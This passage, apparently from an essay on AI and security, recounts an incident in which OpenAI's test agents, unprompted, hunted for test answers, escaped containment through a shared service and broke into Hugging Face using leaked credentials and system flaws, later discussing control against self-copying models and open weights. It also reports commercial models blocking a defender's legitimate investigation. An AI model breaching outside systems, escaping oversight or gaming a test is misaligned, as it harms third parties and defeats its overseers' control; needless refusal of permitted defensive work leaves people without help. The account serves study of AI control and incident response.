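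The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They got in by using login credentials that users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one part of its network to having administrative control over several groups of machines. They shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later analysed how the agents had worked together on the message board.

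Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent came from those 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent. The damage to Hugging Face was far smaller than anything Joy had in mind, but, as he had feared, it came from an ordinary business activity that went wrong.

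Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged it. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first hostile action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Containment at Hugging Face therefore took about four and a half days.

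OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. The agents had been leaving messages for one another in the shared service since May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed such tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out again through a different flaw.

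OpenAI did not realise that its agents might be responsible for the intrusion until 20 July, when, after another alert, it found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. It began containment that day, 12 days after the July escape and almost eight weeks after agents had first used the service to reach the internet. It shut down the models involved over the following days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The outside review covers only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, so the account of the earlier weeks comes mainly from OpenAI.

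Most of the failures were familiar. Many systems relied on one shared service, users had left credentials in public, and people saw alerts without understanding what they meant. The measures that worked were familiar too: monitoring, cutting connections, replacing credentials, and comparing evidence with another company. OpenAI also reported the flaws privately to the maker of the shared service. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) points to release notes that credit OpenAI with reporting eight of them.

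Some remedies for AI systems have no equivalent for worms. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways the company did not intend. A developer can train a model differently or give it clearer limits. In OpenAI's tests, the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. But these remedies help only while the developer, or someone else who wants the limits, controls the model.

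OpenAI did have that control. The models ran on its own computers, and the agents operated Hugging Face's machines remotely, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the models. If the agents had set up working copies of the models elsewhere, shutting down the originals would not have been enough. The incident is therefore good evidence that ordinary security still works against AI intruders, but it provides little evidence of how well that security would work against a model that copies itself.

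### Harms that have no patch

In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned whether AI researchers should adopt the software industry's habit of open disclosure. Their paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examines when publishing a discovery helps defenders more than attackers. This depends on whether attackers would have learned of it anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a fix exists that defenders can spread easily. Software companies can usually supply such a fix, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers can't count on one, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which nobody can update like software. For example, no patch will make people better at telling a relative's voice on the telephone from a program's imitation of it.

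A self-copying model could cause harm by exploiting software flaws or people's trust. If it breaks into machines, it mostly uses flaws that somebody can patch, so the computer virus precedent applies fairly well. If it pays for machines with money from fraud, defence depends on how carefully banks and cloud companies check their customers, and on police who can act across borders.

Publishing a model's weights also differs from publishing a flaw. A patch can eventually make a published exploit useless on nearly every machine, but patching does not reduce a published model's ability to find other flaws.

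### The case for open models

Hugging Face's response to the intrusion is a good argument for open models. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines without sending stolen credentials to another company. It advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

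GLM-5.2 was also the model that directed the copying in Anthropic's October test. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, using the model in a replicator would have been harder, but Hugging Face could not have run it on its own machines in July. Limited access for verified defenders might have met that need if they had been verified before the attack.

Kurzweil's hope for widely shared AI is plausible where there are many capable defenders. Thousands of companies could use open models to search their own systems for flaws and intruders, which would leave an AI that copies itself fewer machines to use. This would protect against a person using a malicious model as well as a model acting on its own.

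But widespread access does not mean that every machine has a defender. Hugging Face had a security team and the chips to run GLM-5.2, while the owner of a cheap TV box has neither and may not know that it needs updates. Anthropic studied such devices because they are often poorly secured. Their manufacturers would have to protect them, as Microsoft protected PCs by turning on the Windows firewall by default. Many of the boxes already in homes will probably never receive an update.
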